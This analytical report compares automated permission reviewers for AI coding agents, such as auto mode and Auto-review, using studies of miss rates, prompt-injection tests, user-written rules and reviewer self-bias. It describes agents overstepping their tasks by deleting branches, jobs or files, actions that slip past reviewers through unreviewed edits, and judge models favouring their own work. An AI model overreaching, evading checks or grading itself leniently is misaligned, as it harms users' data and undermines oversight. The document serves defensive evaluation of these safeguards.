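A vendor could split the review between a model and the user, with the model sorting the actions and the user deciding the doubtful ones. Snowflake's CoCo works roughly this way. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this arrangement on 113 people from outside the software industry.

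Each participant supervised an assistant through a simulated day of travel, which took about eleven minutes. The assistant proposed 18 actions, described in plain language. Eleven, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the participant's private messages.

One group of participants decided on every action. For a second group, Claude Sonnet 5 had sorted the actions in advance, allowing eight and leaving ten for the participant to decide. The third group first set standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

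| | Person decides on every action | Model sorts, person decides the rest | Person's standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 142 of the 308 prompts about those actions (46%). The model spared each participant eight prompts but left them no better protected against overreach than they were without it, because they still decided whether to approve those actions.

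Yan told the group that saw fewer prompts that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of. That group still approved slightly more overreach than the group that saw everything, although with groups this small the difference could be chance.

Suppose auto mode had referred the 937 commands it blocked to the testers, and they had decided as they did in the study. Based on Anthropic's two-by-two table, they would have stopped only 137 commands, or 13.0% of the table's total. That is slightly fewer than they stopped without auto mode, because the six commands that only the testers caught would have run without a prompt. A warning from auto mode might have made the testers more careful, but it would have had to change hundreds of their decisions to stop nearly as many commands as blocking them automatically.

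In Yan's study, though, three of the ten actions the model passed to participants were necessary, including the ride to the airport. Blocking all ten would have stopped every overreach, but also 27% of the work participants wanted done. A reviewer has to be better than this one at telling necessary actions from overreach before a vendor can let it block actions instead of asking the user.

Some of the approvals were also reasonable. In the model-sorted group, 84% of participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many people would welcome it, and an action is no longer unauthorised once the user knowingly approves it. Excluding the call, the group's approval rate for overreach falls from 46% to 40%. The remaining approvals are harder to attribute to helpfulness. 36% of participants let the assistant permanently delete an old work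 record, and 43% let it read their private messages. But none of these actions was as plainly dangerous as the commands in Anthropic's study, so the two experiments' catch rates are not directly comparable.

The reviewer's two options described earlier, blocking the branch deletion or asking the developer, now look less equal. Blocking the command saves the branches even if the developer isn't paying attention, while asking makes their survival depend on the developer's answer. After repeated blocks, Claude Code returns to approval prompts, so it gives control to the user just when the agent has kept trying something suspicious, whereas Codex stops work.

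### Rules that postpone the decision

The group that wrote its own rules, the closest test of the view that users should supply the check themselves, had the weakest protection. Its rules let through about 20 percentage points more overreach than having people decide on each action, after adjustment for the different actions and their order. They also let through about 14 points more than the model-sorted arrangement, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

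The participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision until a prompt appeared. Of the 35 participants, 16 chose "ask" for all four kinds of action. The "ask" rules produced 199 prompts about overreach, and the participants approved 133 of them (67%). "Allow" rules let only 15 overreach actions run automatically.

Yan cannot say why people with their own rules approved more of the prompts they saw. Part of the reason may be that stricter participants had already chosen "never", which removed some likely refusals from the count. But that can't explain the whole difference, because counting actions that ran or stopped automatically, 60% of overreach went ahead in this group, compared with 40% among people who decided on everything.

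Participants also sometimes approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day began, they said how the assistant should handle similar situations. In the group with rules, 56 of the later prompts concerned an overreach action that the participant had said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them. They may have thoughtfully reconsidered, since a specific request can seem more sensible than a general description, or they may equally have been drawn to a button that let the assistant carry on.

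The "never" rules, which left nothing to decide case by case, blocked all 31 of the overreach actions they covered, but they also blocked 11 necessary ones. For private information, they would have blocked no necessary actions, because every action of that kind in the simulation was overreach. Only ten of the 35 participants chose "never" for that category. If all of them had, and had changed nothing else, the group would have blocked 54% of overreach, the same as the model-sorted group, instead of 40%. It was understandable that the others kept the decision open, because they could not have known that no task would require private information.

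The same distinction applies to an employer choosing between an ask rule for pushes to the main branch and protecting the branch on the server, and after Yan's experiment the ask rule looks much weaker. The experiment does not count against deny rules written by a security team that knows its own systems, because Yan's participants were members of the public choosing among three options for four very broad categories.

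Users who write their own rules may still depend on the vendor's model to apply them, for example to recognise that an action is a deletion. In the study, Yan decided beforehand which rule covered each action. In a separate test, a model had to work this out from the descriptions of real software tools, and it would have let 14% of the relevant tools past a "never" rule.

Data & Society (2026), a research institute, studied agents in a computational biology laboratory. It uses "steering" to mean setting an agent's task, limits and permissions before the agent starts. The institute considers steering, monitoring during the work and auditing afterwards all necessary, but finds limits to each. Steering can fail when people put off setting a limit, as Yan's participants did when they had the chance to set one.

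The study also has weaknesses. Yan worked alone, and the participants had no real money or private data at risk. Late in recruitment, Yan assigned new participants only to the group with rules, so the final groups weren't fully randomised. The result was similar among the 94 people who remained from the original random assignment, where rules blocked 25 points less overreach than asking people to approve each action. However, only 16 of them had written rules.

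Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, with no reliable difference between the groups. A vendor that chose among these designs using satisfaction surveys could therefore pick the least protective one.

### What a better prompt might contain

Anthropic's testers may have approved some commands because they couldn't tell what the commands would do. Yan's participants approved nearly half of the overreach that the model referred to them, even though their prompts named the data, the recipient or the amount of money in ordinary language.

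Clear wording can't help when a command's effects depend on something the prompt leaves out. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and compile the program again. The agent proposes "make clean && make", a routine command that runs whatever steps the project defines for it. The same command can be harmless in one project and do damage in another. Even a developer who reads it carefully would have to investigate the project to tell the difference.

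*Shall We Approve?* tested what information helps an approver decide, using language models as the approvers. When the models saw only a command's text, they blocked both dangerous commands and their harmless counterparts. Predictions of what each command would do reduced the harm but not the number of harmless commands blocked. Observations of its actual effects reduced both, and the resulting system blocked only 1% of the harmless counterparts. A language model reads everything it is given, but a person on their sixtieth prompt may not, so these tests show only which information is useful.

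For the branch clean-up, a prompt based on observed effects might list the forty branches the clean-up would remove and mark the twelve that contain a colleague's recent work. That would give the developer something to recognise, and it could also help the built-in reviewer.

The form of the question might also matter. *Are You Sure?* (2026), an experiment on how people respond to agents that mislead them, draws on earlier research into security warnings. That research found that people often ignore one-time notices, and that continuous reminders can counter the habit. Claude Code instead requires a user to spell out a dangerous action before clearing a block. Typing "delete these branches on the server" probably requires more thought than clicking "allow", but neither Anthropic nor Yan has compared the two.

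Users could make some decisions after the agent acts. A developer who can restore a deleted branch in a minute, for example, does not need to have noticed the prompt asking to approve the deletion. Yan suggests that, for reversible actions, an assistant could give the user a short countdown in which to cancel, or let the user undo the action later. It could also turn repeated approvals into a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to one person while still asking about strangers. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents whose actions are limited, easy to observe or reversible.

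## Tests of automated reviewers

Auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed its paid testers. Its published miss rates in 2026 range from under 6% to 81%, depending largely on which actions the testers chose.

Vendors ran or paid for most of these tests, but two came from university researchers. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests, using a set of tasks they call AmPermBench. In October, *Shall We Approve?* compared auto mode with several other approval systems, including one its authors had built.

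| Date | Ran the test | Paid for it | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Auto mode on 10,000 real actions | 0.4% false blocks |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Auto mode on 52 real overreach actions | 17% missed |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Auto mode on 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% missed |
| April 2026 | Trębacz and colleagues (OpenAI) | OpenAI | Auto-review on real requests to leave the sandbox | 99.1% approved |
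| April 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Auto-review on synthetic overreach | 90.3% denied |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Auto-review on synthetic prompt injections | 99.3% denied |
| April 2026 | Ji and colleagues | Not stated | Auto mode on 253 actions under ambiguous requests | 81.0% missed overall; 70.3% missed and 31.9% false blocks among reviewed actions |
| August 2026 | Apollo Research | Anthropic | Auto mode on synthetic attacks placed in real coding sessions | Miss rate fell from 12% to 7% |
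| August 2026 | Trajectory Labs | Anthropic | Both products on 72 prompt injections, ten attempts each | 0% succeeded against auto mode, 5.83% against Auto-review |
| October 2026 | *Shall We Approve?* | Not stated | Auto mode, running other companies' models, on two sets of tasks | Harm in 14.8% and 62.7% of tasks; 3.9% false blocks |

### A 17% miss rate from 52 actions

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from dangerous commands that an agent tried to run during real work. But the sample had only 52 actions, of which the reviewer missed about nine, so a standard 95% interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In the earlier worked example, the vendor built the reviewer only if it caught more than 72% of dangerous actions. At a 30% miss rate it would catch only 70%, so the vendor would not build it.

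The interval accounts only for chance. Anthropic knew about these 52 actions because an employee had denied them or someone discovered them afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed aren't in the set, and they may be harder for a model to notice too. Anthropic also used the set to tune the reviewer's first stage and to decide what the classifier should read. For both reasons, the miss rate on new cases could be higher than 17%.

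Most of the misses came from the second stage. The fast filter alone missed 6.6% of the overreach and 1.8% of the synthetic leaks. The second stage raised those figures to 17% and 5.7% by releasing actions that the filter had correctly stopped. Anthropic could avoid those misses by blocking everything the filter flags, but that would wrongly block 8.5% of harmless actions. Over 720 reviews, a developer would face about 61 false blocks instead of three.

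Anthropic tried to correct the second stage's errors by rewriting its instructions, but reports that none of the changes did more good than harm. It described the reviewer as a substantial improvement for people in bypass mode but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checks every action. Its later experiment with paid testers suggests that few people check this carefully.

### OpenAI's answer key

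To measure false blocks, Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review on user-approved requests from OpenAI's own staff. Auto-review approved 99.1% of them, so its false-block rate was 0.9% if the users were always right.

But OpenAI built the reviewer partly because users approve commands they don't understand. Some of the 0.9% may have been dangerous commands that the reviewer was right to stop, and some of the 99.1% may have been mistakes that both the user and the reviewer made. So the figure is better evidence that Auto-review won't annoy people than that it makes correct decisions.

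OpenAI's 0.9% covers only requests to leave the sandbox, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%. OpenAI reports that 99.93% of all actions went ahead, including those that ran inside the sandbox without review. Codex interrupts the agent less often than auto mode, blocking seven actions in 10,000 rather than about 40, because it reviews far fewer actions.

OpenAI's real traffic contained too few dangerous actions to test Auto-review on, so it used synthetic cases. Auto-review missed 9.7% of the synthetic overreach, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of a different set taken from real sessions. The lower rate doesn't show that Auto-review is better, because a case written to be dangerous may be easier to recognise than one that arises in the middle of a legitimate task.

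OpenAI says in a footnote that the 99.3% for prompt injection covers only attacks that run code from elsewhere, steal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI also counted destructive deletions and data tampering, the score fell to 90.2%. OpenAI says the reviewer mostly allowed the additional cases because the damage wasn't serious enough, and that its researchers often agreed. That may be reasonable, but the lower figure is more relevant to a team worried about losing branches.

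OpenAI also reports a score of 96.1% on the hard version of a test called MonitoringBench. The reviewer succeeds on a session if it would reject any action in it, so it can get credit for stopping the tenth step of an attack even if the third had already done damage. OpenAI published no sample sizes for its safety tests, so readers can't calculate a margin of error like the one for Anthropic's 52 actions.

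### Why AmPermBench found so many misses

Ji and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich tested how auto mode handles requests like "clean up old branches". They gave an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 four kinds of task: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting faulty services and deleting stored files. Each kind had 32 versions, which differed in how clearly the user named the target, how many targets the request covered, and whether the environment was low-risk or high-risk.

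A fixed rule determined what the user had authorised. For example, if the user asked the agent to clean up "my stale job for ticket 4812", the agent was allowed to cancel only that user's job for that ticket, though the cluster also held jobs with very similar names. The researchers ran the tests in simulated environments and examined each action that changed something.

| | Unauthorised, allowed | Unauthorised, blocked | Authorised, blocked | Authorised, allowed |
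|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions (253) | 115 | 27 | 22 | 89 |
| Commands the classifier reviewed (160) | 64 | 27 | 22 | 47 |
| File edits it did not review (93) | 51 | 0 | 0 | 42 |

Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unauthorised actions, or 81.0%. The researchers' 95% interval, which allows for one request producing several related actions, runs from 73.8% to 87.4%. The classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised commands it reviewed and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. The false-block rate over all 253 actions was lower, at 19.8%, because Claude Code allowed every file edit.

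Ji and colleagues consider the unreviewed edits their most important finding. When the agent couldn't find the usual program for deleting a stored file, it often opened the project file that listed the stored objects and removed the entry there. Claude Code treats this as a routine edit, so the reviewer didn't check it. The agent was using the tool it had, not trying to evade the reviewer. The same thing could happen in real projects whose files control live infrastructure, although the missing program was a feature of the simulation.

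However, the edits explain only a small part of the difference from Anthropic's 17%. Leaving them out lowers the miss rate by about 11 percentage points, to about 70%, which is still more than 50 points higher. The rest of the gap probably comes mainly from the workload. AmPermBench puts authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, so almost every decision is a borderline case. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work in which an agent went too far by accident, and some were probably much easier to spot. This is why Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's.

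The classifier also doesn't receive the output of the agent's commands, so it couldn't check who owned a job. It seems to have relied on how broad a command looked. Auto mode missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when the request covered a wide range, although differences between the tasks explain part of that trend. The classifier rarely blocked a command to delete one colleague's branch, but was more likely to block a command to delete several branches from the server.

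In Anthropic's example of a branch clean-up, the agent uses a pattern to match many branches on the server, the kind of broad command that the classifier is more likely to catch. In the AmPermBench version, auto mode allowed 17 of 22 unauthorised actions. All of them were git commands that the classifier had reviewed, so unreviewed edits can't explain those misses.

Auto mode blocked more actions in the high-risk environments, but it wasn't much better at distinguishing actions it should block from those it should allow. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while its false-block rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% in bypass mode. The difference of four tasks out of 128 could be chance, since the researchers ran each task only once in each mode.

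The study has some weaknesses. Another model, Claude Opus, judged which actions were unauthorised, and a person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44. At that rate, about 30 of the 253 labels would be in dispute, but even if all 30 were actions wrongly counted as misses, the miss rate would still be 76%. The study's age is a larger limitation. The researchers tested the April version with one model as the agent, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information and a stricter definition of consent. Those changes address some of the errors that AmPermBench exposed, so a repeat of the study could give a noticeably lower miss rate.

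### The outside tests that Anthropic commissioned

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, for a two-week trial. Apollo placed synthetic attacks in records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones had succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public.

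Apollo tested the new version on attacks it had shared with Anthropic and on others it had withheld. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on the withheld attacks are better evidence, because Anthropic couldn't have adjusted the classifier to fit them. In that set, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If its miss rate on that set had also started at 12%, it would now be just under 8%.

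The improvement was real and probably extends beyond the attacks that Apollo disclosed. But Anthropic did not publish the number of attacks or say whether the stronger classifier also blocked more harmless actions. It cautions that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% isn't an estimate for normal use.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, running each one ten times. In each scenario, a successful attack would have led to something irreversible, such as stolen data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review, 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded.

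Ten attempts at the same scenario are not independent tests. If each of the 72 scenarios counts as one test, zero successes are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

The test also shows little about auto mode itself, because attacks on the same Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average in bypass mode, which has no reviewer. That would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced all 720 attacks. The reviewer had almost nothing to stop, so the near-perfect result is mainly due to the models that ran the agent. By contrast, 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol (137 of 720) succeeded in Codex's Full Access mode. Auto-review mode, which combines the reviewer with a sandbox, prevented about 69% of those successes. Claude Code was safer in this test, but the Codex results are better evidence that built-in checks can stop attacks.

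Several details limit the comparison between the two products:

- **Versions:** Trajectory Labs tested the versions available on 17 July 2026, before OpenAI updated Auto-review. Anthropic acknowledges that the update could change the results.
- **Browser:** both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, without the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. Anthropic therefore describes the results as a measurement of the underlying model rather than of every safeguard a customer might have.
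- **Attacks:** the attacks had been refined against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not in the comparison. An attacker who refined them against a current model might do better. Attacks developed on one Claude model might also transfer more easily to other Claude models, or Anthropic might have trained the newer ones to resist them.

Anthropic also paid for the test and published the results in a product announcement, where it did much better than a rival. It disclosed these limits and gave the attack rates for its own models without auto mode, which makes the results more useful. But a vendor has less reason to publish a comparison it loses, so customers can't assume the result is typical.

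### Harm that the command does not reveal

*Shall We Approve?* is a later independent test of auto mode, with other companies' models in place of Claude. The researchers ran the official Claude Code program with GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model, as the agent and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna as the classifier, and kept Anthropic's rules and instructions. Their results are therefore evidence more about the design than about the accuracy a customer would get with Claude.

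The SABER set of 682 tasks contains legitimate requests that could lead to harm, such as a leaked password or deleted data. With auto mode, 14.8% of the tasks ended in harm. A task also counts as safe if the agent never attempts anything harmful, so this figure doesn't measure how often auto mode fails to catch a harmful action. With no approval system, the same agent caused harm in 19.7% of tasks, but it was running in different software, so auto mode may not account for the whole difference.

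In the other set, the harm is hidden inside a tool that the user asks the agent to run. In one task, the user asks the agent to deploy a project by running a supplied tool, which also overwrites one of the project's source files. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks is paired with a harmless task that uses the same request and the same command. Auto mode blocked the command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and 3.9% of the harmless ones. Of the dangerous tasks, 62.7% ended in harm. A stronger classifier would have the same difficulty, because the text it reads is identical in both cases.

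The researchers' own system, Caper, runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace before deciding whether to keep the result. In the deployment task, Caper found that the tool had replaced the source code with a comment, so it blocked the command and restored the file. The agent then completed the deployment by copying the files itself. The researchers also replaced auto mode's classifier in Claude Code with Caper, using the same two models. On SABER, 10.0% of tasks then ended in harm, compared with 14.8% under auto mode. On the tasks with hidden harm, the share was 6.9% instead of 62.7%.

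The second improvement is so large partly because the researchers assembled those tasks to expose the weakness that Caper addresses. The SABER result is probably a better guide to ordinary work, because others wrote its tasks. Caper can undo changes to files but not a message that has already left the machine, so it has to run commands without network access first. It delays each command it allows by only about half a second, not counting the time the model takes to decide.

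The study did not test Codex, because most of the harm in these tasks happens inside the workspace, where Auto-review does not check actions.

*Ajar* (2026), a comparison of agent defences, explains that researchers can test auto mode only inside Claude Code, because Anthropic hasn't released auto mode's source code or offered it separately. They first have to get the agent to propose a dangerous action, and how they do that can determine the result. In *Ajar*'s tests, auto mode allowed every action when the instruction was in the user's message. The researchers got meaningful verdicts only after moving the instruction to the system prompt, the background instructions that the agent receives before the user's first message. This fits Anthropic's design, in which a user's request can count as consent, but it means a careless test could make the reviewer look useless.

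### Sandbox or reviewer

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, welcomed auto mode as better than asking people to approve every step. But he noted that it still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and he asked for more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. He doubted that any version of auto mode could protect a user whose agent follows a project's instructions and runs a malicious package. The tests with hidden harm have since supported this concern.

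According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, a post on a personal blog, an outside researcher reported later in August that attacks beyond the commissioned test set had succeeded against auto mode. The reply he received pointed to operating-system isolation and control of network connections. That is close to Willison's position, so nobody in this exchange was claiming that the reviewer could replace a sandbox.

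The case for a sandbox is strongest against theft, because a sandbox doesn't depend on a reviewer recognising the attempt. It can also make an agent more convenient to use by reducing interruptions. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut approval prompts in Claude Code by 84%.

As with the branch clean-up, a sandbox is much less useful when the agent needs access to the thing it might damage. In AmPermBench, the user's jobs and other people's jobs were on the same cluster. A reviewer could in principle tell them apart, but auto mode usually failed to.

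In some of these cases, a better solution is to give the agent narrower permissions. If the cluster lets each account cancel only its own jobs, the agent can't cancel a colleague's job even if it misreads the request. The deployer has to arrange this, because the vendor doesn't control the cluster. Narrower permissions also won't help when the user has authority over everything at risk, as when a developer owns both the branches they want deleted and the ones they want to keep.

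The dispute is partly about which danger matters more. Willison worries most about prompt injection, which firm limits on access guard against well. Anthropic tuned its classifier for overreach and honest mistakes, which often happen within access the user deliberately granted.

### Can a model fairly review its own work?

In both products, the company that trained the agent's model usually trained the reviewer's model too. In AmPermBench they were probably the same model, because the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Anthropic had said in March that its classifier did too. If a model tends to approve of its own decisions, the vendor's reviewer could be least reliable on the actions it is meant to check.

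OpenAI's code-review tool uses the same underlying model as Codex, the agent that writes the code. Trębacz and colleagues found that programmers changed their code in response to 46% of the tool's comments on changes written entirely by Codex and 53% of its comments on changes written by people. The tool also found a larger share of known bugs in human-written code than in model-written code, and its performance fell faster on model-written code when the researchers gave it less computation.

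These results could mean that a model is somewhat worse at finding its own mistakes, but there are other explanations. Codex may receive different kinds of work, and programmers may ignore comments on code they didn't write. A comment can also be correct even if nobody acts on it. OpenAI concluded from these indirect comparisons that the tool remained similarly effective on both kinds of code.

In controlled experiments for *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Anthropic, asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of actions such as changing code or leaking emails. The models were often more lenient when an action was presented as something they had just done than when the same action was presented in a new conversation. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted instruction if it was presented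 as their own.

The researchers also measured how often the model rated a randomly chosen correct piece of code above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%. The model did this 99% of the time when it rated the code in a new conversation, 92% when it rated the code in a later reply, and 89% when it wrote and rated the code in the same reply. More reasoning did not reliably help.

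Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference to the bias, which came from where the code appeared in the conversation. Starting a new conversation largely avoided it. This is reassuring about the published designs of auto mode and Auto-review, which both use a separate model call. But Anthropic's newer server-side review runs as part of the requests that already run the agent's model. Khullar and colleagues warn that developers may be tempted to save money by asking for a verdict as a follow-up in the agent's own conversation, so customers have good reason to ask whether the server-side reviewer starts a new one.

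Reviewers can still show favouritism in a new conversation. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on scientific requests, used three models as judges, two of which were also contestants, and hid the names of the models they were judging. For each of these two, the researchers measured the gap between the score it gave itself and the scores it gave the others. They then subtracted the same gap in the other judges' scores, so that a model would not look biased just because it was better. The excess was 0.83 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, about twice the difference between first and second place, and 0.11 for Grok 4.5. GPT-5.6 Sol also ranked another OpenAI model second of nine, while both other judges ranked it fourth.

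Models may favour their own answers because they recognise their own style. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found stronger favouritism when a judge correctly identified an answer as its own. The bias also grew with answer length on two sets of questions, one about health and one about programming. A shell command is usually much shorter than the answers in these studies and offers less style to recognise. The bias might therefore be small when a reviewer sees only commands, as in Anthropic's original design, and larger when it also reads the agent's explanations.

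Using a reviewer from another company would reduce this risk, but it would not make the reviewer accurate. The October test of auto mode paired a Chinese agent with an OpenAI classifier, and the classifier still couldn't detect the hidden harm. Models can be poor judges even when they aren't told who wrote the work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked models under this condition whether finished code was correct. The models were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

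Deciding whether a user authorised a deletion is a different task from finding a bug, so the 53% doesn't apply directly to auto mode or Auto-review. But both studies suggest that a reviewer needs evidence from outside the model. In a separate experiment, Cuadron and Gupta had agents attempt chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the last. When the code failed hidden tests, telling the agent so and giving it one chance to fix the code raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. Caper's model likewise made far fewer false blocks once it had a record of what each command did.

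To test same-model review directly, researchers would give both vendors' reviewers the same proposed actions, some from Claude and some from GPT models. They could already test Auto-review this way, because its code is published. To test auto mode's classifier, they would need Anthropic to make it available outside Claude Code.

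## What users and vendors do in practice

In daily use, many of an agent's actions never reach a reviewer, because the user has allowed them in advance or turned the reviewer off. Most figures on how often this happens come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which collect them from their own products and use them to argue for their own reviewers.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. It takes this as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them. That may well be true, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to show it, because most commands an agent proposes are harmless and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them too. In the earlier worked example, where one action in 720 was dangerous, a user who rejected only that action would approve 99.9%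 of prompts. OpenAI's reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives, and Trębacz and colleagues present that rate as a strength.

How well users check commands depends on which 3% they reject. A careful user might refuse every dangerous command along with some clumsy ones. Someone who refused 3% at random would have the same approval rate but would stop only 3% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, because the testers should have refused every planted command and rarely did.

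The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. The rejection rate more than halved, perhaps because users grew more careless, but newer models may also have proposed fewer bad commands. The people answering prompts had probably changed as well, since some users who disliked the prompts had moved to auto mode.

Users are much more critical of plans. Claude Code can describe what it intends to do before it changes anything, and users reject 39% of these plans. A rejection can mean only that the user wants a revision, and a plan contains more choices to disagree with than a command that lists some files. Still, the figure suggests that developers push back when asked about their own intentions. A plan to "delete forty branches from the team's server" would show the developer the misunderstanding at the start, instead of in one prompt among dozens. Something would still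 have to check that the agent's commands followed the plan.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with several hundred sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. Some of them had apparently stopped approving each step and started watching the work instead. Watching can catch an agent drifting from its task, but a deletion usually finishes before anyone can interrupt it. The comparison may also partly reflect who keeps using the product, since people who dislike giving an agent freedom may stop.

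### Rules that remove the prompt

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic says that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which runs whatever code the agent gives it. Its wording leaves unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules. In the first case, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that lets the agent do nearly anything. In the second, about 24% of active users did.

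OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff, a sizable minority of whom allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox (Trębacz et al.). People who work at an AI company presumably know what Python can do, so impatience seems a more likely explanation than ignorance.

These rules are a bigger problem for user-supplied checks than the approval rate is. If a developer has a rule that allows Python commands, the agent can run a script that deletes the team's branches, and the developer sees no prompt. Auto mode protects users by suspending such rules, which they may have set months earlier, but the rules return when the user switches to another mode.

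A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions also started in bypass mode. This can be reasonable in a disposable environment that holds nothing valuable, where Anthropic tells people to use it, but the figure includes sessions on developers' ordinary machines too. When users reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files, an OpenAI lead said this had happened mostly with full access on and no sandbox or Auto-review (statement reposted by Willison, 2026).

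Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That number includes anyone who clicked once to stop prompts about a harmless command, so it is less alarming than it looks.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's best evidence from real use is a comparison of sessions that its safety systems flagged for review in May and June 2026. All came from account holders who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database.

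Anthropic found unrequested harm of at least that severity in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose their own mode. People who follow Anthropic's advice on high-stakes production changes would use manual approval for the work where serious harm is most likely. Other differences could favour manual approval. For example, auto mode sessions probably run longer and contain more actions, which would make the gap wider per action than per session.

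Looking only at flagged sessions can also make two equally safe modes look very different. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and exactly 24 in each caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged all the harmful sessions, plus 976 harmless ones in auto mode but only 357 in manual mode, the harm rates among flagged sessions would be 2.4% for auto and 6.3% for manual. Longer sessions might attract more harmless flags because they contain more for the systems to react to.

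The grading also adds some uncertainty, because a model had to decide what each user had asked for, and people can disagree about that even in a request as short as "clean up old branches". Anthropic also did not report the number of sessions. With 100 in each group, a gap of this size could easily be chance, but with 500 it probably would not be.

Even if auto mode did reduce harm, its reviewer might account for only part of the reduction. Auto mode also suspends users' broad allow rules. Those rules apply in manual mode, so some of the harmful actions in "manually approved" sessions may have run without anyone seeing a prompt. A vendor could get any benefit from suspending the rules without building a reviewer.

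The comparison is therefore weak evidence that auto mode is safer, though it is somewhat reassuring that the flagged sessions didn't suggest it was less safe. Anthropic could have learned more when it changed the default in August by switching randomly chosen accounts a few weeks before the rest and grading random sessions from both groups. The users' own choices and the flagging would then have affected the results much less.

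### What early customers gained and what they still check

Anthropic also says that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review). Here too, users chose their mode, and the developers who adopt a new feature first may already have been the most productive. An agent that works unattended might also split its work into more, smaller changes, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure their quality.

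*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. This is much more convenient, but it follows almost directly from replacing prompts to the user with a model, and the figure does not measure safety.

The article also describes three companies that are satisfied with auto mode, though Anthropic picked them. At one of them, the self-driving technology company Nuro, engineer Kai Zhou had begun building a reviewer that sent each pending action to a small model, approved the routine 90%, and passed anything sensitive to a person through Slack. Zhou dropped the project when Anthropic released auto mode. A capable deployer can evidently build its own check, but this one had little wish to maintain it once the vendor supplied one.

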